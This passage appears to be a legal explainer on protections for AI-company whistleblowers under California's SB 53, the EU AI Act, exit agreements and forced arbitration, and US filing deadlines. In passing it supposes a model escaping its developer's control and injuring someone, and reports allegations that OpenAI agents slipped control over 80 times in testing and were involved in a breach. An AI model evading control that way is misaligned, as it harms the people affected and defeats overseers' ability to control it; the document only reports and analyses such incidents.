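If an incident does qualify, any employee in California can lawfully report the developer for missing the deadline. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has escaped its control and injured someone. The company has until 16 March to tell Cal OES. On 10 March, a sales engineer can't yet report a missed deadline to the Attorney General, and she isn't among the safety staff who may report a danger even if no law has been broken. From 17 March, she can report a breach of SB 53 if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company never filed. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, she has to wait only 24 hours.

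An employee will have difficulty finding out whether her company filed an incident report. California's public records law doesn't give her access to these reports, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell its staff about them. An email in which a manager decides against filing would give her reasonable cause, but the company's silence probably wouldn't. The Institute for Law & AI says this gives companies an incentive to tell employees when they have reported an incident, since doing so would prevent needless complaints to the Attorney General.

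If an OpenAI employee had complained in early August that the company should have reported the Hugging Face breach, she could have credibly argued that her belief was reasonable, because Arnold and Llerena found the law unclear. After Snow's statement, the same complaint about a similar incident would be weaker.

### Reporting inside the company

A covered employee can report to anyone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Other staff have a similar choice under section 1102.5 when they report a breach of law. None of them has to report to the company before going to the government.

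Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. Each month, the company must tell an employee who has used it how the investigation stands and what the company has done, so it needs a way to reply without knowing her name, such as a numbered account. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that any of them accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the material about the accusation.

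The quarterly report may be the most useful part of this system. A manager will find it harder to ignore a junior researcher's complaint if the directors will read it within three months. The directors also can't easily claim later that nobody told them.

Anonymity offers less protection than it seems to. If a report concerns an evaluation that six people ran, anyone who knows the team could probably guess who wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI says companies can probably identify reporters, especially if they restrict the channel to covered employees, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. Opening the channel to all staff would help a little, but not when only six people could have written the report.

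SB 53 requires the channel to be "reasonable" without defining the word. A company could have its in-house lawyers receive the reports, although their duty is to the company and they might later help defend it against the person who reported. An executive could also run the channel through which staff complain about him, because the rule about accused officers applies only to the quarterly report. SB 53 doesn't specify a confidentiality policy for the channel either.

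A company's whistleblowing policy can fill some of these gaps by naming who reads a report and who investigates if the complaint concerns senior management. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in its summer 2025 safety index that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full policy. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their internal procedures, so job applicants and outside experts can compare companies' reporting channels only if the companies choose to publish them.

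### Reporting to the government

Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the US Attorney General, and whether a member of Congress counts as "a federal authority", the law's other outside recipient of reports. The doubt about the Attorney General probably matters little, because the US Attorney General is already a federal authority and SB 53 expressly lets covered employees use a hotline that California's Attorney General runs.

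The doubt about Congress is more serious. A researcher who briefs a senator's staff about a danger could learn in court that the law didn't protect the conversation. If she also sent the information to the Attorney General, the law would protect that report, but her employer could still argue that it fired her for the briefing.

Companies send their incident reports to Cal OES, but SB 53 does not list it as a recipient of a covered employee's warning about a danger. Section 1102.5 does protect an employee who tells Cal OES about a breach of law, because the office is a government agency. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the agency's portal. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send, but it may choose whether to review those from the public.

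The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality in these outside channels. The law does exempt covered employees' reports from public records requests, and it requires the Attorney General's annual summary of those reports to preserve their confidentiality. But the Attorney General may pass an individual report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, he must weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security, among others, but the law does not require him to weigh the risk to the employee.

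The hotline offers a little more protection. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, which governs it, requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but does not protect it as clearly afterwards. That is a serious weakness if an agency needs to question the company, because detailed questions about a particular test can reveal who described it.

SB 53 does not protect workers for going to the press, and it makes no explicit exception for emergencies. If a worker tells her manager and the Attorney General about an imminent danger and neither acts, she has no more protection under the law for then telling a journalist than if she had gone straight to one.

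### What an agency can do with a report

The Institute for Law & AI doubts that a report will lead to much action. Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and the institute found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A safety researcher who warns about a lawful but dangerous test can therefore be protected, while the office that receives the warning may be unable to stop the test.

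On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws over the Hugging Face breach, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He is seeking a court order and civil penalties. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. OpenAI could still contest these allegations at trial. If they are accurate, an employee who knew of the more than 50 incidents that were not publicly reported would have had information that the state wanted.

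The lawsuit came four months after the breach, so it is weak evidence that the Attorney General could act on a warning before any harm occurred. A nuisance claim is easier to bring once a company has suffered an intrusion. An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 gives him a more direct case, because he can seek a penalty from a large developer for failing to file a required report or follow its safety framework without showing that anyone was harmed.

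Agencies also need staff who can understand the reports they receive. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks, and argue that the state must make sure it receives enough detail about serious incidents. Michael Chen, a member of their writing group, now works at Cal OES, which suggests that the agency is acquiring some expertise.

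California has so far published little evidence of whether the system works. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers and the public to the reporting portal but gives no count of submissions. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

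From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on covered employees' reports. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. A low count from Cal OES would be hard to interpret, because it would not have to include the Hugging Face breach or Anthropic's October cases. The Attorney General's count may be more informative, since employees can report dangers that companies don't have to report.

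### Reporting in the European Union

The European Union's central recipient for workers' reports about the largest AI models is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. In November 2025, the office opened an online tool that insiders can use to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. The tool encrypts reports and lets the office question the people who sent them without learning their identities. For about the first eight months, however, the Whistleblower Directive's ban on retaliation didn't yet cover these reports.

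The directive also requires the recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, noted in its recommendations to California. SB 53 requires monthly updates, but only for reports made through the company's anonymous channel. It sets no deadline for California's Attorney General to respond to an employee's report.

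The directive generally forbids recipients of a report to reveal the reporter's identity to anyone except the staff who handle reports, unless she explicitly consents. Courts and investigators can sometimes require disclosure. The directive can also protect a worker who goes public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The researcher who has no protection under SB 53 when she turns to a journalist may therefore be protected in Europe.

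Companies' own reporting duties are also broader in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A single death can qualify, and so can serious harm to property or the environment, with no $1 billion threshold. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty would probably still not cover the Philadelphia tip, but it could well cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face if the model involved was already on the EU market.

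The AI Office can also do more than Cal OES with the information it receives. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model, require it to reduce a risk and impose fines. An employee's report can give the Commission grounds to use those powers, but if the model is still in development, the employee would first have to persuade the office that the AI Act applies.

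## Exit agreements, secrecy clauses and forced arbitration

A worker who decides to report a danger has usually already signed contracts that limit what she may say and where she may sue. Her hiring papers normally include a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which bars her from sharing the company's confidential information. When she leaves, the company may offer an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which bars her from criticising the company, and a release, which waives any claims she already has against it. Either set of papers may also contain a pre-dispute arbitration agreement, which sends future claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

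American law generally lets adults sign away their rights unless the contract would violate an important public policy. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, courts sometimes refuse on that ground to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. But someone deciding whether to speak can't count on this, so a company can get much of the benefit of an unenforceable clause by having people sign it.

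Courts are more likely to enforce a release, and usually do if the company gave the worker something in return that it didn't already owe her. Suppose a developer fires an engineer for reporting a danger, and she then accepts three months' pay in exchange for a release. She has probably given up her retaliation claim, even if she could have proved it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people, this was likely worth millions of dollars.

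An ordinary exit agreement offers departing workers extra money in exchange for silence, and those who refuse lose nothing they already had. OpenAI instead put at risk compensation its staff had already earned. In two cases that Vox examined, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing what he had learned there.

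Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the day after the Vox story in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even to people who declined to sign. He said he was genuinely embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity.

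OpenAI began contacting former employees to release them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless those obligations also bound the company. Going by Altman's wording, Kokotajlo would keep his equity too.

The threat may have worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because the company had no reason to take shares from a departing employee who kept quiet to protect them. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another developer could have offered its own staff similar terms the next day.

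### What a contract can no longer forbid

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, has since barred frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that "prevents" a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to a recipient the law recognises. Because the ban covers enforcement, it should also defeat clauses signed before 2026. A second ban covers contracts that prevent reports of other breaches of law under section 1102.5, but it only stops developers from entering into them.

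Both bans cover only the safety staff SB 53 calls "covered employees". Other staff, such as sales engineers, have to rely on section 1102.5, which forbids any employer to adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents staff from reporting breaches of law. They could reasonably argue that an NDA the company gives to everyone counts as a policy.

Exit agreements matter most to former staff, whose protection is less certain. SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention past responsibilities. If a researcher resigns and later tells the Attorney General about a danger she saw while employed, the company may argue that she is no longer covered. Courts must read the act liberally, which helps her, but no clause expressly covers people who have left.

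If OpenAI offered a safety researcher its 2024 exit agreement today, SB 53 would prohibit the company from using it to stop her from reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General. SB 53 would not affect her promise never to criticise the company in public. California's Silenced No More Act limits the use of exit agreements to hide unlawful acts in the workplace, so she might be free to speak publicly about conduct she reasonably believes is illegal. The promise would probably still bar her from publicly criticising the company over a danger that involves no illegal conduct.

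The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has an older and in one respect stricter rule. Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) bars "any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It is easier to show that a contract impedes a report than that it prevents one. For example, a company could argue that an exit agreement does not prevent a worker from reporting if it allows her to contact an agency but takes away part of her severance when she does.

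The SEC has applied the rule to unenforced clauses. On 22 May 2026 it announced a settlement with the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements had required staff to give up any whistleblower award from the commission. The SEC treated the clause as a violation whether or not Foot Locker had enforced it or deterred anyone (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Foot Locker paid $148,000 even though it had removed the wording before the SEC contacted it. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale describes an earlier case in which the commission applied the rule to a privately held company, so being private doesn't exempt an AI developer.

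The rule helps AI staff only when they have information about a possible securities violation. A researcher who knows that a developer falsely told investors an outside laboratory checks every model may have such information, but one who knows only that a planned test is reckless probably doesn't. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI staff wrote to the SEC that the company's NDAs broke the rule. But the SEC decides whether to bring a case, and a penalty the size of Foot Locker's would matter little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

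Trade secret law also limits what a worker can disclose, whether or not she signed anything. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that she can safely disclose secret information only when it concerns a violation. This leaves a gap in SB 53's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law. If a safety researcher sent the Attorney General a secret test method to explain such a danger and her employer sued her over it, she would have to argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation.

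### How a claim goes to arbitration

Suppose a safety researcher signed an arbitration clause with her offer letter in 2024. In 2026 the company fires her for making a report to the Attorney General, and she sues under SB 53 in a California court.

The company responds with a motion to compel arbitration, which asks the judge to send the dispute to an arbitrator. The judge decides only whether a valid agreement exists and covers the dispute, not whether the company retaliated, and many clauses leave even those questions largely to the arbitrator. The company has to act reasonably soon. The games company Roblox spent about a year trying to get a customer's case dismissed before it asked for arbitration, and lost its right to arbitrate, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Play Now, Arbitrate Later*.

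If the judge grants the motion, the lawsuit stops while the arbitration runs. MLex's *Privacy claims over WhatsApp security must be arbitrated, US judge rules* (2026) reports a typical order, which stayed a consumer case against Meta because the agreement covered every claim. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 law that governs most of these clauses, a company that loses the motion can appeal immediately, and a federal trial court must then pause the case. A worker who loses the motion normally has to finish the arbitration before appealing.

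An arbitrator, often a retired judge or an experienced lawyer, hears the case in private and without a jury. The parties usually choose the arbitrator through a body such as the American Arbitration Association (AAA) or JAMS. The company generally has to hand over fewer documents than in court, which hurts a worker whose case depends on internal messages about her dismissal. The arbitrator should apply the same law as a judge, including SB 53's rule on who must prove what.

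California courts generally require an employer that imposes arbitration to pay the costs that a worker wouldn't face in court, but a worker may have trouble enforcing this. The Northern District of California (2025) describes a dispute in which Krzysztof Sywula asked the arbitrator to make the company Teleport Mobility pay his $60,000 in arbitration fees. The arbitrator refused, then restricted Sywula's part in the proceedings because he hadn't paid. A state court had told him to raise the matter after the arbitration. He challenged the award afterward and lost, and the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld that result in August.

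The arbitrator's decision is close to final. A judge can overturn it if there was corruption or evident bias, or if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the law or the evidence. *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration* (Berg, 2026) reports that a former Tesla employee who had lost a race discrimination claim in arbitration failed to meet this "high bar" in May 2026. If an arbitrator wrongly decides that an information-security engineer is not a covered employee under SB 53, she probably won't be able to get the decision overturned.

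### Why a state ban is fragile

California can't declare forced arbitration clauses void, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration for worse treatment. Under the Act, an arbitration agreement is enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any contract. A state court can therefore throw out a clause that a company obtained by fraud or one that is grossly unfair.

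In 2019 California tried to get around this with AB 51, which barred employers from requiring workers to give up their right to sue under the Labor Code or the state's discrimination law to get or keep a job. Legislators left every signed clause enforceable to avoid a clash with federal law, so an employer could have committed a crime by requiring a clause that the courts would uphold.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, challenged AB 51 before it took effect. A divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld most of the law in 2021 but later reconsidered, and in February 2023 it ruled two to one in Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta that federal law overrode AB 51. The panel reasoned that penalizing employers for requiring arbitration agreements is an obstacle to those agreements even if they stay valid. SB 53's retaliation claim is part of the Labor Code, so if AB 51 had survived,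 a safety researcher could have refused an arbitration clause for that claim and kept her job offer.

A ban written into SB 53 would probably have failed for the same reason. California can still review particular clauses for fairness, and companies lose some motions to compel arbitration. In January 2026, a state judge refused to send a former Meta engineer's bias suit to arbitration (Kim, 2026, *Meta Can't Arbitrate Suit Alleging Bias Against White Workers*).

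The government can also bring cases. The US Supreme Court ruled in EEOC v. Waffle House in 2002 that a worker's arbitration clause does not bind a government agency that never signed it. A public official can therefore sue over retaliation in court even if the worker signed such a clause, but the worker depends on that official to take up her case.

### Where Congress has voided the clauses

Congress has exempted some claims from its arbitration law but not others. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or breaches of SEC rules. The Dodd-Frank Act amended it in 2010 so that employers cannot use an agreement signed before a dispute to force a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim into arbitration.

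Dodd-Frank also created a retaliation claim, with double back pay, for people who report to the SEC. Congress did not ban forced arbitration of that claim. Two federal appeals courts, the Third Circuit in Khazin v. TD Ameritrade (2014) and the Second Circuit in Daly v. Citigroup (2019), have concluded that companies can send it to arbitration. Congress had voided arbitration clauses elsewhere in the same act, so the judges declined to read a ban into a section without one.

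Erin Daly could not be forced to arbitrate her Sarbanes-Oxley claim, but the court dismissed it because she had not first filed it with the Labor Department, as the act requires. Her Dodd-Frank claim did not require that filing, but it went to arbitration.

Congress made another exception in 2022, when it gave people who allege sexual harassment or assault the right to refuse arbitration. This could help an AI worker whose case involves both harassment and a safety report, but only if the harassment claim is strong enough. In August 2026, a federal judge sent a discrimination suit against Mark Zuckerberg's foundation to arbitration because the alleged harassment was not severe or pervasive enough (Eslinger, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Foundation Can Arbitrate Gender Bias Suit*).

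| Retaliation claim | Does the law void a pre-dispute arbitration clause? | Likely forum for a worker who signed one |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | The Labor Department, with a route to federal court |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Arbitration |
| SB 53 | No | Arbitration, unless the clause fails under general contract law |
| Section 1102.5 | No | Arbitration, unless the clause fails under general contract law |

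### What this means for a claim under SB 53

SB 53 does not mention arbitration and has no general rule against waivers. Its bans on contracts concern disclosures, and a clause that sends a retaliation claim to an arbitrator doesn't prevent anyone from telling the Attorney General about a danger. A developer with a properly drafted clause can therefore probably move an SB 53 case from court to arbitration. The pending federal bill has a general rule against waivers, which Bullock and Arnold quote, and would also void arbitration clauses for its own claims.

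The researcher keeps her rights under the act when her claim goes to arbitration. A company could argue otherwise, because SB 53's rule of proof applies in "a civil action" and "the court" may award lawyers' fees to a worker who wins, and an arbitration is neither a civil action nor a court. The argument should fail, because agreeing to arbitrate changes only who hears her claim. But she would have to persuade the arbitrator of this, and judges don't usually correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes. California's arbitration procedure lets her ask a court for a temporary order if the arbitrator's ruling would come too late to be of use.

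It is hard to know how many AI staff are subject to mandatory arbitration, because companies seldom publish their employment contracts. In a 2017 survey, Alexander Colvin, a labor scholar at Cornell University, estimated that 56 per cent of non-union private-sector workers in the United States were subject to it. Google, one of the large AI developers, announced in 2019 that it would stop requiring its employees to arbitrate disputes.

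Meta still relies on arbitration agreements. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge thought former Meta workers' claims about the use of AI in layoffs were probably better suited to arbitration. At OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the offer letter shows whether an employee must arbitrate, so a recruit would do well to check it before signing.

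### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A company can use an arbitration clause to bring claims as well as to defend against them. Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company, now Meta, fired her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement that included a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration clause, and Meta says she took a $780,000 payout with the agreement (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). Eight years later she wrote *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's executives of sexual harassment and of courting Chinese officials.

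Meta applied for emergency arbitration on 7 March 2025, four days before publication. The arbitrator held a hearing on 11 March and issued an order the next day. Wynn-Williams did not attend. According to her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), Meta had sent notice only to an old email address, though it knew of others that worked.

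The order barred her from promoting the book and from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta. It also required her to stop the book's distribution and retract earlier comments as far as she could. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the order applied whether or not she believed her comments were true. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was accurate. He found that Meta would probably win on the contract and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order (Insurance Journal, 2025).

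The order bound only the former employee, because the publisher had signed no agreement with Meta. The publisher told reporters that the order had no effect on it, according to Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*. It kept selling the book, which became a bestseller.

Wynn-Williams asked the same arbitrator to lift it, and he refused on 31 March. By her account, he suggested that she could not even talk informally with legislators, since they might repeat her allegations. She still testified at a Senate hearing on 9 April. Meta has asked for $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, and in March 2026 it asked for further penalties over her public appearances. She sat through her own panel discussion at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, without speaking.

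In June 2026 she went to federal court, arguing that the order violated her First Amendment right to free speech and that the 2022 law on sexual harassment let her refuse arbitration. On 4 September the judge ruled that she had given up her challenge by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year (Atkins 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). A worker who thinks an arbitration is unlawful therefore needs to challenge it in court early, when she is least likely to have found a lawyer.

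Meta disputes her story and told KQED that it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behavior, and that an investigation had found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta describes her lawsuit as an attempt to sell books. The arbitration is private, so much of the detail about it comes from her lawyers.

Meta obtained its order five days after applying for it, but the full hearing was set for October 2026, about 19 months later. She was under restrictions for all that time without a full hearing on them.

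An AI researcher who reports only to the Attorney General is much better protected, because SB 53 forbids a developer to use a contract against that report. If she also gives an interview or writes an essay, a developer with a non-disparagement clause could seek an emergency order against her public statements within days. An order as broad as the one Meta obtained would leave her unsure what she could still say to anyone.

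### The case for arbitration

Employers defend arbitration as quicker and cheaper than court for both sides. AI developers can also argue that it keeps dangerous information secret. A trial over a safety researcher's dismissal might depend on exactly how she got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, and neither the company nor the public wants that disclosed in open court.

The claims about speed and cost have some support. Colvin studied 3,945 employment cases handled by the AAA between 2003 and 2007 under procedures written by employers. Cases that ended in an arbitrator's decision took just under a year on average, much less than comparable court cases. The employer paid all the fees beyond a small filing charge in 97 per cent of cases, so Sywula's experience is unusual.

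Employees won 21.4 per cent of the decided cases, and the median award was $36,500, both below the figures for court trials. The mean award was $109,858. Including the cases employees lost, the average was about $23,500 per decided case (0.214 × $109,858), which is less than many AI engineers earn in a month or two.

However, comparing arbitration with trials makes the courts look better for employees than they are, because it leaves out workers whose cases a judge dismissed before trial. A 2019 study for the US Chamber of Commerce, which has an obvious interest in the answer, reported that employees won 32 per cent of the time in arbitration and 11 per cent in court. Theodore Eisenberg and Elizabeth Hill found in 2003 that, civil rights claims aside, higher-paid employees did about equally well in arbitration and in court. AI engineers resemble that group more than they resemble Colvin's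 claimants, most of whom earned under $100,000 a year. None of these studies separates out whistleblowers, so at most they show that a well-paid engineer can still win in arbitration.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for forced arbitration than it seems, because judges can seal documents, close part of a hearing and limit who may read the evidence, as they regularly do in disputes between technology companies. For example, a judge could seal the recipe for a pathogen and still publish a ruling on whether the company punished the person who found it.

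The greatest drawback of arbitration for a law as new as SB 53 may be the loss of published rulings. It is still unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee and what makes a risk "material". Every developer and employee could read a court's ruling on those questions, but an arbitrator's decision would settle only one engineer's case, and the next person in the same job would still have to guess at the answers before reporting anything.

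## Filing deadlines and agency backlog

A worker who is free to take her case to a court or an agency can still lose it by filing late. If she files in time, she may wait so long for a ruling that she gives up. She can look up the deadline on the day her employer dismisses her, but not how long a ruling will take, which depends mostly on how many investigators the agency has and how many cases they are handling.

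### How long she has to file

One dismissal can give rise to claims under several laws, each with its own deadline.

| Claim | Where she files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | OSHA | 30 days |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | OSHA | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank | Federal court or arbitration | Six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learned the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years |
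| Section 1102.5, by complaint | California Labor Commissioner | One year |
| Section 1102.5, by lawsuit | Court or arbitration | Three years |
| SB 53 | Court or arbitration | Probably three years |
| New York, section 740 | Court or arbitration | Two years |
| Britain | Employment tribunal | Three months, or six for acts on or after 1 October 2026 |

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which has the shortest deadline in the table, rarely covers AI risks. It protects a technician who complains about exposed high-voltage cables in a data centre, but not a researcher who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon. Sarbanes-Oxley is more useful to AI staff, though mainly to those at publicly traded companies.

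SB 53 sets no filing deadline, so a California court would probably apply the state's general three-year limit for claims based on a statute. A worker who also wants the civil penalty under section 1102.5 has one year to sue for it.

Britain's time limit for employment tribunal claims was due to double from three months to six in October 2026. Stevens & Bolton's *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026* (2026) explains that the longer limit applies if the employer's act, or the last in a series of acts, falls on or after 1 October. Forsters' *Employment Rights Act implementation* reports that the government's updated timetable gave the same date, and FIS's *new employment rights what you need to know* (2026) also gave it in early September. A worker who can file within three months would still be wise to do so, because this avoids a dispute over which limit applies.

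The EU directive leaves the deadline for retaliation claims to each country. In Germany, a worker generally has three weeks from receiving written notice of dismissal to challenge it in a labour court. A researcher in Berlin may therefore have far less time to bring a claim than a colleague in San Francisco, even though her warning may have broader protection.

### When the clock starts

Under the federal laws, the filing period usually starts when the employer tells the worker of its decision, even if she stays on the payroll after that. If a company tells an engineer on 1 March that her job will end on 31 March, a 30-day deadline expires on the day she leaves. California courts generally count from the day the job actually ends.

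Each act of retaliation has its own deadline under the federal laws. Suppose a company demotes a researcher in January and dismisses her in September. If she files a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint in October, she is in time to challenge the dismissal but too late to challenge the demotion, although she can still use the demotion as evidence. In Britain, a tribunal can treat linked acts as a series and count the time limit from the last one.

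She also has to complain of retaliation to the right office. A warning to California's Attorney General about a dangerous model is not a retaliation complaint and does not stop any of these deadlines from running. OSHA may excuse a late Sarbanes-Oxley complaint if she complained of retaliation to the wrong agency within the deadline, but this isn't guaranteed.

According to OSHA's *Statutes*, the agency accepts complaints orally or in writing and in any language, so a worker with one day left to file can do so by telephone.

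### How the Labor Department decides a case

OSHA is the first of several bodies that may hear a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. Suppose an engineer at a listed company reports that it misled investors about its safety testing, and the company dismisses her.

An OSHA investigator first checks that an engineer's complaint meets the law's basic requirements, then asks the company for its account and lets the engineer reply. The investigator may also interview witnesses, read documents and try to mediate, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The law gives the Labor Department 60 days for this stage, but the engineer doesn't automatically win if the department misses that deadline.

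OSHA then issues written findings and, if it finds retaliation, orders the company to remedy it. Either side has 30 days to object. If neither does, the findings become final and no court can review them. An engineer who waits five weeks to respond to a dismissal letter has therefore probably lost her claim, even if the investigator was plainly wrong.

After an objection, the case goes to an administrative law judge, who works within the Labor Department but decides independently. The judge considers the evidence afresh in a hearing much like a trial without a jury. The losing side then has 14 days to ask the department's Administrative Review Board to take the case, and 60 days after a final decision to go to a federal appeals court.

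Each stage can take a year or more. In 2019 Colin DeBuse, a trainee captain, reported that another pilot at Nicholas Air had left the cockpit in flight when nobody else aboard was qualified to fly the plane. The airline later suspended him without pay for 15 days. He won before an administrative law judge and then before the review board in December 2024, and a federal appeals court rejected the airline's challenge in September 2026, according to AVweb's *Nicholas Air Loses Appeal in Whistleblower Case*. About seven years after his report, he was entitled to about $2,700 in back pay, plus interest and legal costs.

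### When only the government can sue

A worker has much less control under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. OSHA investigates her complaint too, but it cannot order the employer to do anything. If it finds retaliation, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue the employer in federal court. J. J. Keller's *Results of the investigation* lists two other laws that work this way, on asbestos in schools and on shipping containers. Under most of the other whistleblower laws it enforces, OSHA can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay her lost wages.

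If the department declines to sue, the employee can't bring the case herself. If OSHA dismisses her complaint, she can only ask the agency to review its own decision. The average age of pending review requests fell from 332 days to 85 in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

The government seldom sues on behalf of whistleblowers. OSHA completed 2,964 whistleblower investigations in fiscal 2018 and referred 44 of them, or 1.5 per cent, for possible suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Complaints Up; Investigator Count Down* (2019). About three in five new cases that year came under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, so even if all 44 referrals did too, only 2 or 3 per cent of workers with such a claim could have had their case go to court. Settlements were more common, ending 23 per cent of all completed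 cases.

### The right to leave for court

A kick-out right lets a worker move a slow case from the agency to a court. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she can sue in federal court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. The court hears the case from the beginning, and either side can ask for a jury.

A Sarbanes-Oxley complainant can take her case to court if she has no final decision within 180 days of filing. An OSHA rejection is not final if she objects in time, so a complainant rejected on day 100 can still take her case to a jury on day 181, even if an administrative law judge is about to hear it. Since the full process almost never ends within 180 days, nearly every complainant who keeps her case pending can go to court.

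A worker has to file a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaint with OSHA before she can sue. Erin Daly lost her claim against Citigroup because she had skipped that step. A worker who learns of the requirement after the 180-day deadline usually can't file late.

DeBuse could not move his complaint from the agency to federal court, because the aviation law he used contains no kick-out right. An employer loses little by contesting every stage if it knows the worker has to wait for the agency. If the worker can go to court, the employer has to consider that a judge may soon order it to hand over its internal messages. The kick-out right can therefore improve a settlement offer even for a worker who never uses it.

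Some workers have good reasons to keep their cases at OSHA instead of moving them to federal court. OSHA investigates without charging them, while a federal lawsuit usually requires a lawyer and can take two years or more to reach trial. Kellee Kruse, a lawyer for employees, told Bloomberg Law in 2019 that some clients want OSHA to finish because they think a favorable finding will strengthen their case on appeal. OSHA said that since 2017 it had closed about 300 cases so that workers could refile them in federal court, a small share given that it was closing about 3,000 cases a year.

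SB 53 doesn't require workers to file with an agency first, so a safety researcher in California can sue as soon as her employer retaliates. Her main obstacle is an arbitration clause, if she signed one. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would instead start AI workers' claims at the Labor Department, so the department's speed would matter even to workers whom no federal law now protects.

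### How long OSHA takes

OSHA received 14,125 whistleblower complaints in fiscal 2025. It docketed 3,352 of them, meaning it opened an investigation, and turned the rest away at the start. In 2019, Bloomberg Law listed late filing among the usual reasons for rejection, along with complaints about conduct that no OSHA-enforced law forbids. OSHA does not break down these rejections by reason, so nobody outside the agency can tell how many workers lost their claims because they filed late.

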